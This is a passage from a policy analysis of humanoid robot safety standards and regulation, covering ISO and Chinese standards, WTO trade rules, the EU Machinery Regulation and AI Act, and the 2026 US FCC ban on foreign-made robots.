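| Remote control | Cryptography standard proposed; no text available | ISO 10218 sets conditions for activation and gives local control priority | R15.06 follows ISO 10218; no humanoid text available |
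| Traceability | Permanent identity code; data recorder proposed, no text available | ISO 10218 requires records of safety functions and settings; no shared register | No dedicated text available |

The Chinese and ISO approaches could complement each other. ISO's separation formula helps an integrator prevent an accident, and China's identity code helps an investigator find the robot's history if one happens. China's proposed ethics standard would also assign duties to developers, manufacturers, operators and recyclers, as Zhou and Zhang report, whereas ISO 10218 concentrates on the manufacturer and integrator. 'Emotional off switches' and safe stopping distances can't replace each other, because the first are meant to protect lonely people from manipulation and the second to prevent physical injury.

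The two committees working on falls still have time to learn from each other. If they keep to their schedules, China's mechanical safety standard and ISO 25785-1 will both be finished around mid-2028. Chinese drafters could adopt ISO's fall test or write one for shopping malls and homes, where ISO 25785-1 will not apply.

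## How standards become conditions of sale

ISO can publish a fall test, but it can't stop anyone from selling a robot that fails it. A government can block those sales by writing the standard into law or by accepting it as the easiest proof that a robot is legal. Large buyers can do something similar by requiring the standard in their contracts.

### The WTO duty to use international standards

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to use relevant international standards, or the relevant parts of them, as a basis for their technical regulations when those standards exist or their "completion is imminent". Governments may depart from a standard if it would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate objective, for instance because of the climate or a fundamental technological problem. Legitimate objectives include human safety and national security.

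A small country that copies an ISO standard to save work also gets some legal protection for its safety rule. WTO judges presume that a rule following an international standard is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, and a country that challenges the rule has to prove otherwise.

A government has to notify other WTO members of a draft rule that could significantly affect trade if no relevant international standard exists or the draft departs from one. It has to do this while it can still change the text. The WTO recommends allowing at least 60 days for comments, and normally six months between a rule's publication and the date it takes effect. Governments can shorten the process in an emergency.

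China will probably have to notify the WTO of most of its nine proposed mandatory standards for humanoids. Zhou and Zhang report that the ethics standard is meant to fill a gap in China's own mandatory rules, and ISO has no obvious equivalent. Foreign robot makers will have a better chance to comment on the drafts than in MIIT's seven-day consultation on starting the projects, but China doesn't have to accept their comments.

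The agreement doesn't list the organisations whose standards count as international. ISO, the IEC and the ITU are the usual examples. In a 2012 case about "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna, the WTO's Appellate Body held that such an organisation must be open to the relevant bodies of all WTO members. The United States has long argued that standards from bodies such as ASTM can qualify. The case for counting a specification from the ITU's focus group on embodied AI as an international standard would be weak, because the ITU treats it as preparatory.

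### A ruling about sardines

The leading case on this duty was about the labelling of tinned sardines. A 1989 European regulation reserved the name "sardines" for one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, which lives mainly in European waters. Peru exported a related fish, *Sardinops sagax*. The Codex Alimentarius, a set of international food standards, let sellers call that fish sardines too, if they added a detail such as the country or species to the name. Peru began the dispute in March 2001, according to the US trade representative's summary, *Trade Description of Sardines*.

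Horn and Weiler (2005) explain in *European Communities-Trade Description of Sardines* that Peru made several claims, but the panel decided the case entirely on the duty to use international standards. The WTO's Appellate Body upheld Peru's victory (*European Communities*, 2002). It reasoned that a regulation can't be "based on" a standard it contradicts, and Europe had banned a name that the Codex allowed. In 2003 Europe changed its rule to let sellers use the name if they also named the species.

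Europe had argued, Just Food reported, that only a few countries had approved the Codex standard. The Appellate Body held that an international standard doesn't need consensus. A country that votes against a robot standard in ISO may therefore still have to use it. The duty to use international standards also applied to a regulation older than the WTO, so governments can't avoid a future ISO standard by regulating first.

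Europe did win on the burden of proof. The Appellate Body required Peru to show that the Codex standard was an effective and appropriate way to achieve Europe's aims. This would be harder to show for robots than for fish labels. Suppose ISO 25785-1 accepts a humanoid that stops by standing still with its motors on, and a country bans such robots from its factories. A government that challenged the ban would have to prove that the ISO method gives workers the level of protection the importing country wants. The 12 interrupted-connection trials by Ding and colleagues would be weak evidence for that.

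A ban on humanoids in shopping malls would be easier to defend, because ISO 25785-1 is written for places that keep the public out. When a committee narrows a standard's scope, governments are freer to write their own rules for everything outside it.

The duty has also become harder to enforce. The Appellate Body stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members. A losing country can now stall a case by appealing to a body that can't hear it. China and the EU, but not the United States, have joined a substitute arbitration system, so a robot dispute between China and the EU could still reach a final ruling.

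### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

From January 20, 2027, most robots sold in the EU will have to comply with the Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which replaces a 2006 directive. Manufacturers have to assess the risks, meet a long list of general safety requirements and put the CE marking on the machine. Importers and distributors also have legal duties, so European sellers can't leave compliance entirely to a foreign manufacturer.

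Some of the requirements fit humanoids badly. Machines must be stable enough not to fall over, and an interruption of the power supply must not create danger. A two-legged robot can't strictly meet either one. But under the regulation, if the state of the art puts an objective out of reach, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible. Without a standard, the manufacturer and the authorities could disagree about how close is possible.

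The regulation has special rules for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Such a system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Software that performs a safety function has to record data about its safety decisions, which must be kept for a year. Every machine must keep a log of its safety software versions for five years after each upload. After an accident, authorities could use this log to find out which version the robot was running, which China's identity code doesn't show.

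The European Union's regulation does not define "self-evolving". A robot that keeps learning in someone's home clearly qualifies, but most vision-language-action models learn before the sale and then stay fixed until the next update. A manufacturer could argue that a fixed model isn't evolving, while an inspector could reply that the regulation refers to machine learning and that the model's behaviour came from training. A narrow reading would exempt many humanoids from the special rules.

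The rules treat updates differently depending on who makes them. If a warehouse installs another company's AI model and the change creates a new hazard that requires extra protective measures, the warehouse may become the robot's legal manufacturer. An update that the original manufacturer planned doesn't count as a "substantial modification". The manufacturer should have covered the update's foreseeable effects in the first risk assessment, which is difficult if nobody has trained the new model yet.

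The regulation excludes several kinds of machine, including those specially designed for the military or police and for temporary research in laboratories. It also excludes "specific equipment" for amusement parks, although an ordinary humanoid that a park buys to greet visitors probably isn't exempt. It excludes household appliances if the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them. A company might try to use this exclusion for a home humanoid with Wi-Fi, since robot vacuum cleaners are already treated as appliances.

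Companies may show machines that don't yet comply with the regulation at trade fairs and demonstrations if a visible sign states this. During a demonstration, they must take adequate measures to protect people. The regulation doesn't specifically require a barrier, but a company that let a humanoid practise kicks within reach of children would struggle to show that its measures were adequate.

### The European route for ISO 25785-1

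A harmonised standard turns the regulation's general requirements into specific limits and tests. Once the European Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a product following it meets the requirements the standard covers. Manufacturers may use other methods, but they then have to show that those methods also meet the requirements, so the voluntary standard becomes the default for most companies.

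ISO texts can become European standards through the Vienna Agreement of 1991, which lets ISO and the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) develop one text and vote on it in parallel. According to DIN, the European project for ISO 25785-1 began on January 9, 2026, under CEN's committee on advanced automation. Its planned name is prEN ISO 25785-1, where "pr" marks a draft. A separate DIN entry shows that the German version followed on March 2.

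If CEN approves the text, its members in 34 countries must publish it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The European Commission then checks whether the standard satisfies the regulation. It can refuse to list the standard, or list it with a warning that some clauses don't give the legal presumption. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2023/1586* (2023) contains an earlier list for the old directive.

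China can influence the ISO text and vote on it, but it has no vote in CEN and no say in whether the Commission accepts the text. Chinese exporters still have a strong interest in a text the Commission will accept, because otherwise they would have to meet ISO and EU requirements separately. European experts can use this interest in the ISO working group by pointing out which clauses the Commission would reject.

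If the European standards bodies refuse the Commission's request for a standard, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate text, the Commission can also adopt its own "common specifications", which have the same legal effect. In October 2026, the Commission proposed reforms to speed up European standardisation and give smaller companies more representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). But SMEUnited, a small-business association, warned in a statement published by EUbusiness, *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), that the proposal could reduce small businesses' role in standardisation to supporting EU legislation.

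ISO 25785-1 should appear around mid-2028, about 18 months after the Machinery Regulation takes effect, but humanoids can go on sale in the meantime. Where there are no harmonised standards, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards, and to consider the state of science and technology to limit their liability. For a humanoid, this could mean combining ISO 10218, the draft of ISO 25785-1 and published research on falls, and two careful companies could reach quite different safe distances from those sources.

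### How the AI Act now treats machinery

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have applied its requirements for "high-risk" AI directly to machinery, alongside the Machinery Regulation. A July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), instead obliges the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation itself. These must apply by August 2, 2028.

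The new requirements must reflect those in the AI Act on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. They must also cover monitoring after the sale and reporting of serious incidents. Reporting could make the biggest difference for humanoids, since most public knowledge of their accidents comes from videos and news stories.

*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, notes that manufacturers should no longer need separate assessments under the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. It adds that the protection will depend on what the Commission writes. Until harmonised standards on AI in machinery exist, manufacturers can rely on those made for the AI Act. That helps only if the AI Act standards are ready, and the EU cited their delay as one reason for the amendment.

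Many humanoids may fall outside the high-risk category. AI is high-risk only if it is a safety component or is itself a product, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product. The amended Act's definition of a safety component excludes AI used only for convenience or efficiency, but includes AI whose failure would endanger people. A model that controls a humanoid's arms probably meets that part of the test. But if the manufacturer can lawfully assess the robot without an outside body, the AI isn't high-risk.

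AI outside the high-risk category is still subject to the Act's general rules. Companies usually have to design AI systems so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless that is obvious. The Act also bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities such as age or disability in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban could cover a companion robot that manipulates a lonely person with dementia, but it is much narrower than China's proposed limit on "excessive emotional companionship".

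### Who may test a robot

Most machines in the EU need no outside approval. The manufacturer tests the machine, keeps the evidence and signs a declaration that it complies. The European Parliament lists six categories that need third-party assessment. Two cover self-evolving systems that use machine learning to perform safety functions, as separate components or as part of a machine.

| Product | Who assesses it in the EU |
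|---|---|
| Humanoid whose safety functions all use conventional software | The manufacturer |
| Humanoid with a self-evolving learned system that performs a safety function | A notified body |
| Conventional sensor for detecting people, sold separately | The manufacturer, if it follows harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body |

A notified body is an independent organisation that an EU country has authorised to assess products. It can examine a sample robot, approve the manufacturer's whole quality system or check robots one at a time.

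The categories matter for the balance software that Ding and colleagues could not certify. If a neural network keeps a humanoid upright during an emergency stop, it arguably performs a safety function, and the robot would need assessment by a notified body. A manufacturer might instead describe balance as part of ordinary walking and sign its own declaration. The Commission could settle the question by adding humanoids to the list. It may add machines that pose a serious risk if, for example, harmonised standards are missing or the methods of assessing risk are uncertain. Its evidence may include accidents and "close calls", which is another reason to record near misses.

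Notified bodies must be established in an EU country, so a certificate from a Chinese or American laboratory can't replace theirs. But they may use subcontractors and subsidiaries anywhere, as long as they take full responsibility for the work. A Chinese laboratory could therefore run a push test on a humanoid in Shenzhen and send the measurements to a notified body in Germany. For robots that need no outside assessment, the manufacturer can put Chinese or American test reports in its file, though the authorities may find them unconvincing.

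Test reports on electrical safety are the easiest to get accepted abroad. In the IEC's CB scheme, certification bodies in more than 50 countries, including China, Germany and the United States, use one another's reports and test only for national differences. No similar scheme covers robot falls, because there is no agreed fall test. The EU has agreements with a few countries, such as Australia, to accept each other's assessments of machinery, but not with China or the United States. WTO rules ask governments to accept foreign results "whenever possible", if they are satisfied that the foreign procedures are equivalent.

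The United States does not require robots to have a general mechanical safety certificate before sale, although its 2026 import ban now matters more to foreign humanoid makers. American employers generally have to use electrical equipment approved by a laboratory that the workplace regulator recognises. Shops and insurers may ask for more. A European declaration of conformity might reassure them but has no special status in American law.

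### How Chinese standards would bind sellers

China's ban on products that fail a mandatory standard also applies to imports. If the mechanical safety standard set a lower limit on arm force than ISO did, an American or German humanoid would have to meet the lower limit in China, whatever certificates it already had.

MIIT's proposals still have to enter the government's formal plan. 国家标准委 (2026), a notice from China's standards administration, added 29 other mandatory standards to that plan, including one on the safe use of AI agents. The notice requires the responsible departments to organise drafting, consultation and technical review. It also requires an English edition of one mandatory standard. Official translations of the humanoid standards would help importers and make the standards easier for other countries to copy.

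It is not yet clear how sellers would prove that a humanoid complies. China requires certification for a list of products, with tests at government-designated laboratories. If it added humanoids to the list, a foreign company might have to repeat tests in China it had already passed elsewhere. Otherwise the company might be able to rely on its own tests, at the risk of penalties if inspectors found a violation.

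Recommended standards can become binding in other ways. A company that publicly declares that its robot follows a standard is legally obliged to comply with it. A buyer can write the standard into a contract, and a city can restrict its subsidies to robots that comply. State-owned companies are particularly important because some help write the standards. China Southern Power Grid, for example, sits on TC08 and would be an obvious buyer of substation robots. Zhou reports that the proposed substation standard is meant to give the industry common tests and overcome users' reluctance to buy.

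WTO law places fewer limits on standards imposed through public purchasing. The agreement on technical barriers to trade doesn't cover specifications that government bodies write for their own purchases, and China has not joined the WTO's separate agreement on government procurement. China could therefore favour its own robot standards in public purchasing, as it did with wireless equipment after suspending its WAPI requirement.

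So far, at least one public programme has relied on performance targets rather than standards. A template for robot deployment plans from the Beijing Municipal Government gives the example of ten robots that plug in test cables at a battery factory, a job in which human workers face high-voltage sparks. The robots must succeed at least 99% of the time, take at most 15 seconds and place the connector to within half a millimetre. The template cites no standard and has no column for safety. Its deployment targets were for November 2026, before the first national standards take effect, so later programmes may well cite those standards.

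### Do Chinese standards travel with Chinese machines?

Railways are the best precedent for a buyer adopting Chinese standards along with Chinese equipment. Chinese companies built the Addis Ababa–Djibouti and Mombasa–Nairobi lines using Chinese standards, largely with Chinese loans. After that, it was easier to buy compatible trains and signals from China. Cuba, Laos and Cambodia adopted China's digital television standard, which determines what kind of receiver households need.

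Chinese carmakers, by contrast, fit a European type of connector to the electric cars they sell in the EU, because the EU requires public fast chargers to have one. They changed their product because the EU already had a standard and a large charging network.

Humanoids are more like cars than railways, since a hotel can buy a single robot without committing the whole country to its interfaces. No importing country is publicly known to have made a Chinese humanoid standard compulsory. This is weak evidence about the future, because the first national standards don't take effect until April 2027 and only about one humanoid in six is a Chinese product sold abroad.

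Companies may be the first to adopt a standard. State Grid's Chilean subsidiary is co-editing the ITU specification for robots that work inside electrical switchgear, and could require it for the robots it buys without any decision by Chile's government. Other Chilean power companies might then copy its tender documents to save time. A country without its own rules could later make the specification compulsory, after its industry had already begun using it.

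### When strict EU rules spread abroad

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules through markets. Companies that want to sell in Europe may find it cheaper to follow its rules everywhere than to make two versions of a product. Bradford gives five conditions for the effect: the market is large, the regulator is capable, its rules are strict, companies cannot avoid the rules by moving elsewhere, and making a separate product for the strict market is impractical.

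In 2023, Apple replaced the iPhone's charging port with USB-C worldwide, ahead of an EU requirement. But in 2024 it launched some new AI features elsewhere while holding them back in the EU, citing EU competition rules. Switching off software in one region is much easier than making a separate phone for it.

A robot maker would face the same choice. Suppose padded limbs and better sensors for the EU add $500 to the cost of each humanoid, and a separate European version costs $1 million to design, test and stock. A company that sells 1,000 robots outside the EU would spend $500,000 to give them all the European hardware, so making one version would be cheaper. Above 2,000 robots, making two versions would be cheaper. Unitree and AgiBot each shipped more than 5,000 humanoids in 2025, apparently mostly in China, so both are probably above that threshold. If the hardware added only $50 per robot,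 the threshold would rise to 20,000, and many more companies would use the European hardware in every robot.

The EU is also a small market for humanoids. Manufacturers shipped nearly 25,000 in the first half of 2026. If IDC's lower figure for China is the share sold there, the rest of the world bought about 5,500, and the EU bought only some of those. Europe has more influence over factory robot arms because of its established strength in industrial machinery, and makers of those arms have long designed them for the CE marking.

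Software rules are the least likely to spread. A company can set a lower walking speed in Germany than in Thailand, or keep decision records only where the law requires them, and it probably would if a restriction made the robot less useful. Rules about how engineers develop and test a model are harder to confine to one region, because a company that trains one model for the whole world has to document its training data only once.

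EU rules can also spread when other governments adopt them. Britain, for example, continued to accept the CE marking on machinery after leaving the EU. For humanoids, though, other governments don't yet have much detail to copy, because the EU has no harmonised standard for robots that can fall over and hasn't written its new requirements for high-risk AI in machinery.

The Brussels effect could work in China's favour too. China is the largest market for humanoids, and its proposed rules on emotional companionship are stricter than the EU's. Chinese companies that build a control for turning off a robot's emotional mode might include it in every robot they export, since keeping it would cost almost nothing. But they could remove it with a software update if foreign customers preferred more affectionate robots.

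## The US import ban, military robots and the prospect of separate markets

A Chinese company can sell a humanoid in the EU if the robot meets the Machinery Regulation. In the United States, meeting a safety standard is not enough to bring a new foreign humanoid to market, because the government has barred new models of most foreign-made mobile robots since July 2026.

### What the FCC banned

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio and telecommunications in the United States, must authorise most electronic devices before anyone may import, market or sell them there. It cannot authorise equipment on its "Covered List". On July 28, 2026, it added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to the list (FCC, 2026). A group of security agencies convened by the White House had sent it a determination the day before, and the law obliges the FCC to act on such determinations.

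The law firm Steptoe sets out the definition of an advanced robotic device in *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). Such a device moves on the ground, works at a distance from its operator and weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station. It has a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls functions such as navigation or data collection. The software can be an AI model and can run on a remote server. The definition excludes cars, trains, drones, underwater vehicles, medical devices and fixed industrial robots.

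A robot built in the United States can still count as "foreign-produced." To avoid the label, its maker must manufacture it in the United States, and American components must make up more than 65% of the total cost of its components, rising to 75% in 2029. If a Texas company builds a humanoid from $12,000 of American parts and $8,000 of Japanese gears and German motors, the American share is 60%, so the robot counts as foreign. The law firm Sidley points out in *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) that parts from allies get no special credit.

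| Robot | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| New humanoid from China or South Korea | Yes |
| New humanoid built in the US, with 60% American parts by cost | Yes |
| New humanoid built in the US, with 70% American parts by cost | No, but it would fail the 75% test from 2029 |
| New foreign robot vacuum cleaner over 2 kg with its dock | Yes, if it has the sensor, connection and software |
| Foreign factory arm fixed to the floor | No |
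| The same arm on a new self-driving base | Yes, if it meets the other conditions |
| Foreign model that the FCC authorised before July 28, 2026 | No |

The security agencies gave two grounds. Dependence on foreign robots could let a supplier disrupt the American economy, and networked robots could let foreign governments watch Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots". According to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), the determination cites cases in which researchers disclosed flaws in Chinese robots that could let outsiders control them or see through their cameras.

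A hijacked humanoid could injure someone, so the security argument for the ban is partly about physical safety. But the ban is based on a robot's origin and doesn't require anyone to test for security flaws. An American humanoid with the same flaws as a banned robot could still be sold, and it wouldn't have to pass a fall test either.

### Old models and their updates

The ban affects only new models. Shops may continue to import and sell models the FCC has already authorised, and owners may continue to use them, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026). But a new variant needs a new authorisation, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026). A Chinese company can therefore keep selling its already authorised 2026 humanoid to Americans, but it needs an exemption to sell them the improved model that replaces it.

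Under rules from December 2025, the listing would also have stopped security patches for robots already in use, but the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) suspended that effect the same day. Until at least January 1, 2029, manufacturers may send software and firmware updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers," such as those that fix vulnerabilities or keep devices compatible with new operating systems. The waiver is less clear about new AI models. An update that helps a robot avoid children would surely qualify, but one that teaches it to fold shirts is harder to describe as reducing harm, and a single update might do both.

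The waiver does not cover hardware changes. If a manufacturer learned from an accident that its robot needed a second emergency stop button, it might need the FCC's permission to add one to the model it sells in the United States. Over several years, Americans could be left with older Chinese designs while buyers in other countries got safer ones.

If the software waiver expired in 2029, robots could keep flaws that their makers knew how to fix, which would defeat the purpose of the ban. An extension seems likely, because the FCC gave foreign drones a similar waiver until January 2027 and, in May 2026, extended it by two years.

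### How foreign makers can win approval

A foreign maker can apply to the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, for a "conditional approval". According to Steptoe, the application must name everyone who owns at least 5% of the company, list the robot's components and their countries of origin, and identify who controls software updates. It must also include a dated plan to manufacture in the United States, with the planned investment and hiring. The deadline is January 1, 2028. Sidley adds that companies must report on their plans every quarter and that the department can end an approval and permanently bar the company from reapplying.

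This process suits a large company that was already considering an American factory. A Swiss or South Korean firm that sells 50 inspection robots a year in the United States could hardly justify building one. K&L Gates reads the process as focused more on commitments to manufacture in the United States than on a purely technical security audit. A company with excellent security can therefore still lack what the department wants.

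Morrison Foerster describes the ban as widely understood to be aimed at China, although its wording treats all countries alike. The ban could have been narrower, like the Commerce Department's restrictions on connected cars, which apply to links with China or Russia and take effect in stages by model year. The robot ban took effect at once and covers friendly countries too. Rainbow Robotics, the South Korean maker of the legged RBQ, therefore needs the same exemption for a new model as Unitree does, though it probably has a better chance of getting one.

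Companies that the government trusts may get quick decisions. The FCC took about three weeks to exempt routers that the American company Netgear makes in Asia, according to Robotics Center (2026), but those exemptions last only 18 months. The guidance for robots sets no fixed term for exemptions.

The main loss for Chinese companies is likely to be future sales. eNCA's *US government bans humanoid robots manufactured abroad* reports that most humanoids sold in the United States come from abroad, particularly China. *FCC robot restrictions cast uncertainty over Unitree and China's consumer robotics exports* (Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese manufacturers were still assessing the ban's effect a few days after the announcement.

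### Changes since August

The FCC has since clarified the ban, without changing its definition of advanced robotic devices, and made one notable exception. On August 20, it advised that the automated guided vehicles that carry goods around factories may count as such devices, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

That mattered to Intel, which uses such vehicles in its American chip plants. *Intel requests FCC waiver from US foreign robot ban* (Hess, 2026) reports that the company worried its machines would stop receiving updates, which could hinder chip production. *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the FCC granted a one-year waiver on October 22 to prevent disruption for Intel's customers. The waiver covers the use, maintenance and specified modification of particular vehicles. It was the first to allow hardware changes to an already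 authorised robot, according to Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* (2026).

Intel could argue that the country's chip supply was at stake. A hospital that wanted better brakes on its delivery robots would find it harder to get the FCC's attention, even though the change would protect more members of the public.

Another FCC proposal could affect safety research. According to K&L Gates, it would cut the limit on foreign robots imported for research and development from 4,000 units to 40. American laboratories need Chinese robots partly because those are the robots people use. Forty robots would be enough for an experiment like Ding and colleagues' emergency stop test, but not for a study of rare falls across a large fleet.

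### Congress and military purchases

The FCC ban doesn't restrict what the federal government buys, so Congress is dealing with that separately. On July 22, the House passed its version of the annual defence bill. Section 163 would prohibit the Pentagon from buying humanoids made by "foreign adversaries", including China, according to Cleary Trade Watch (2026). The section would exempt medical aids and industrial robots permanently installed in controlled factories.

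The House Select Committee on China describes the bill differently in *Effort to Ban Chinese Robots Moves Forward in House-Passed NDAA* (2026), as requiring the Pentagon to begin deciding whether Chinese robots should be banned nationwide. The two accounts may refer to different provisions. Both link the bill to a proposal called the GUARD Act. A separate bill with that short title, the U.S. House of Representatives' *GUARD Act of 2026* (2026), went to the House energy and commerce committee in June.

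Six days later, the FCC ban went further than either provision, but a law would be harder to undo because only Congress can repeal it. The Department of War can exempt a robot or a whole class of robots from the ban by notifying the FCC.

The ban on military purchases may not survive in its original form. A new text of the defence bill dated December 8, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has no section on humanoids in its procurement title, where section 163 had been. A similar ban could still appear elsewhere in the bill.

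### Robots that serve both armies and shops

ISO's robotics committee excludes military applications from its work. The exclusion depends on what the robot is for, so ISO's standards can cover a humanoid when it carries boxes in a warehouse but not when it carries ammunition in an army depot, even though it is just as heavy and just as likely to fall.

Armies have their own safety rules. Under the US military's general standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882E, engineers grade each hazard by its severity and probability, and the greater the risk, the more senior the official who must accept it. This makes sense for soldiers, who sometimes have to take risks that a shop couldn't impose on its customers. But the standard covers everything from aircraft to ammunition, and it doesn't limit how hard a humanoid robot may press against someone's chest.

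The gap matters most when civilians are near a military robot. Many depots employ civilians, and soldiers may bring robots to a flooded town to carry sandbags. An army may also sell its old robots. A warehouse that bought one would need to know whether the army had raised the robot's speed or force limits, and no civilian standard obliges the army to keep a record for later owners. The EU's exemption for specially designed military and police machines is narrower than ISO's, so an ordinary humanoid that a police force buys probably has to meet the Machinery Regulation.

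Military buyers may also influence the design of civilian robots. An army won't want a stop button that an enemy soldier can press, or a data recorder that the enemy can capture and read. A company that sells to both markets could save money by building one robot and letting customers disable these features in software. A shop owner annoyed by frequent stops might then use the same setting to disable the stop button. A civilian standard could prevent this by requiring the button to work regardless of software settings, but the army would then need separate hardware.

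In 2022, six robot companies, including Boston Dynamics and Unitree, pledged not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots or help customers do so. Soldiers can still attach weapons themselves. At an exercise in Cambodia in May 2024, the Chinese military showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back. An American company had exhibited a similar machine in 2021. A manufacturer can refuse to sell to an army, but it has little control over resale.

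### The talks between Trump and Xi

The administration has linked robots to its wider relations with China before. In April, *National robotics push caught in delayed Trump-Xi meeting* (Simple News Channel, 2026) quoted an official who said the White House wanted to avoid inflaming tensions before a summit planned for May. The source is weak, since it is a report copied on an anonymous blog. A successful summit might have led to a softer policy on Chinese robots, but the FCC ban followed in July.

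In September, the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, Axios reported. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that after the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. None of these reported outcomes concerns robots, the import ban or technical standards.

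The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said US and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, which could apply to armed robots. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement from the talks included this. Even a binding agreement would not cover most of the dangers of a military humanoid that carries supplies, such as tripping, because they don't involve military decisions.

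### What happened with drones

American restrictions on Chinese drones began much earlier than those on robots. In 2017 the US Army told its units to stop using drones made by the Chinese company DJI, and in 2020 the Commerce Department restricted exports to DJI. But DJI remained by far the largest seller of drones in the United States through the mid-2020s, because consumers, farmers and many police forces could still buy its drones. Its American competitor Skydio stopped selling to consumers in 2023 to concentrate on businesses, public agencies and the military.

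The FCC's December 2025 ban on new foreign drones was much broader. The FCC had updated the ban four times by July 2026, and it now exempts toy drones, approved military models and, until 2028, drones that pass the test for American-made products. An American robot buyer might reasonably expect similar exceptions. It is too early to judge whether the ban has helped American drone makers catch up.

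Skydio's experience also shows that China can respond by cutting off supplies. In October 2024, China sanctioned the company over its sales to Taiwan. This cut off Skydio's main supply of batteries, and it had to ration them to one per drone. American humanoid makers that use Chinese motors or magnets could lose their supplies in the same way. The 65% rule pushes them to find other suppliers, but it may raise their costs for years.

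The US Remote ID rule requires drones in American airspace to broadcast their identity and position, and regulators accepted a standard from ASTM as a way to comply. DJI built the function into its drones because it wanted to keep its American customers. A country that bans a foreign product gives up this kind of influence over its design. If the United States adopted a fall test for humanoids in 2028, Unitree would have little reason to meet it in models it couldn't sell there.

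### Would the ban protect American safety choices?

Supporters of the ban can argue that it gives American companies time to grow without having to match Chinese prices. A company under less price pressure could afford more padding, better sensors and longer tests. Its robots would also work among American customers and produce the records that ISO's committees value. Tesla and Figure AI have shipped so few humanoids that even modest sales at home would add a lot to their experience.

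But less competition doesn't by itself make a company spend money on safety. With no compulsory mechanical test, a protected company could keep the extra profit instead. The Chinese models that the FCC has already authorised will also continue to compete on price for some time. The ban is therefore more likely to protect American manufacturers than any particular safety choice, unless regulators, insurers or large buyers also ask for tests.

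The opposite prediction, which market shares partly support, is that the ban will leave Chinese standards unopposed in the rest of the world. IDC's figures suggest that buyers outside China took about 5,500 humanoids in the first half of 2026. Companies from outside China made only about 1,250 in total, so if the 5,500 figure is right, Chinese companies must have supplied at least three-quarters of those robots. With less access to American customers, Chinese companies have more reason to look for buyers in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and Europe, and American companies that concentrate on a protected home market may not follow them.

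China could still face opposition over international standards, because the EU has its own law and every national body in ISO can vote on a draft, whichever robots its country buys. The ban doesn't cover fixed factory arms, so American and international requirements for them should stay closely aligned. Separate markets are most likely for humanoids and other mobile robots, where American makers would use domestic parts and Chinese makers would follow China's new mandatory standards.

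American restrictions have disrupted standards work before. After the Commerce Department put Huawei on its trade blacklist in 2019, some American companies held back from standards meetings because they feared that sharing technical information with Huawei's engineers would break the law. The department issued a rule in 2020 to let them take part. The FCC ban shouldn't cause the same problem because it restricts the sale of equipment, not technical discussion. American engineers can still discuss fall tests with Unitree's engineers at ISO. But a company that sells only in its home market, where no law requires the test, has less reason to send engineers to those meetings.

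## What influence other countries, buyers and users still have

A country can influence robot standards without making robots. It can vote on a draft, lend an expert to run a working group, pay for injury research, or refuse to buy robots that fail its own tests. South Korea is trying most of these methods at once, while Ireland has had to choose among them because it usually has only one person to send. The timing also matters, since some methods work only before ISO publishes a standard and others only afterwards.

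### Coalitions of national bodies

If all 33 P-members of ISO's robotics committee vote, nine objections are enough to block a draft, so a coalition doesn't need any large countries. Objecting also takes few resources, since each national body needs only an engineer who can study the draft for a week or two and write a technical objection that ISO can't disregard. Governments stopped the ITU's facial recognition standard by jointly opposing it, although a similar draft on vehicle recognition went ahead.

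A coalition of countries would be more useful proposing a new standard than blocking a draft. If nine countries rejected ISO 25785-1 because it leaves out shopping malls, neither malls nor warehouses would have a standard for robots that can fall. Five countries willing to provide experts could instead ask for a standard on humanoids at public shows, with a minimum distance between robot and audience. They would still need two-thirds of the votes, but few national bodies have a reason to oppose barriers at shows. China might well join them, since the three accidents of 2026 happened there.

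European countries can also object through EU law, because assessors check a draft against that law before the European Commission cites the standard. Between March 2024 and March 2025, the assessors handled 243 requests across all kinds of machinery and found 198 drafts (81%) non-compliant, according to NSAI's *Annual Report 2025*, from the robotics committee of Ireland's standards body. When they commented on ISO 10218, the international working group met to resolve the comments with as few technical changes as possible. These checks give Europe influence over a text that other regions also use, but each rejection makes manufacturers wait longer for an official standard.

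### Running a working group

Between 40 and 50 experts attended an ISO meeting on humanoid safety in Barcelona, according to Werner in *Global Initiative Plans ISO Safety Standards for Humanoid Robots*. In a group that small, one well-prepared person can comment on every clause, and the convenor has even more influence.

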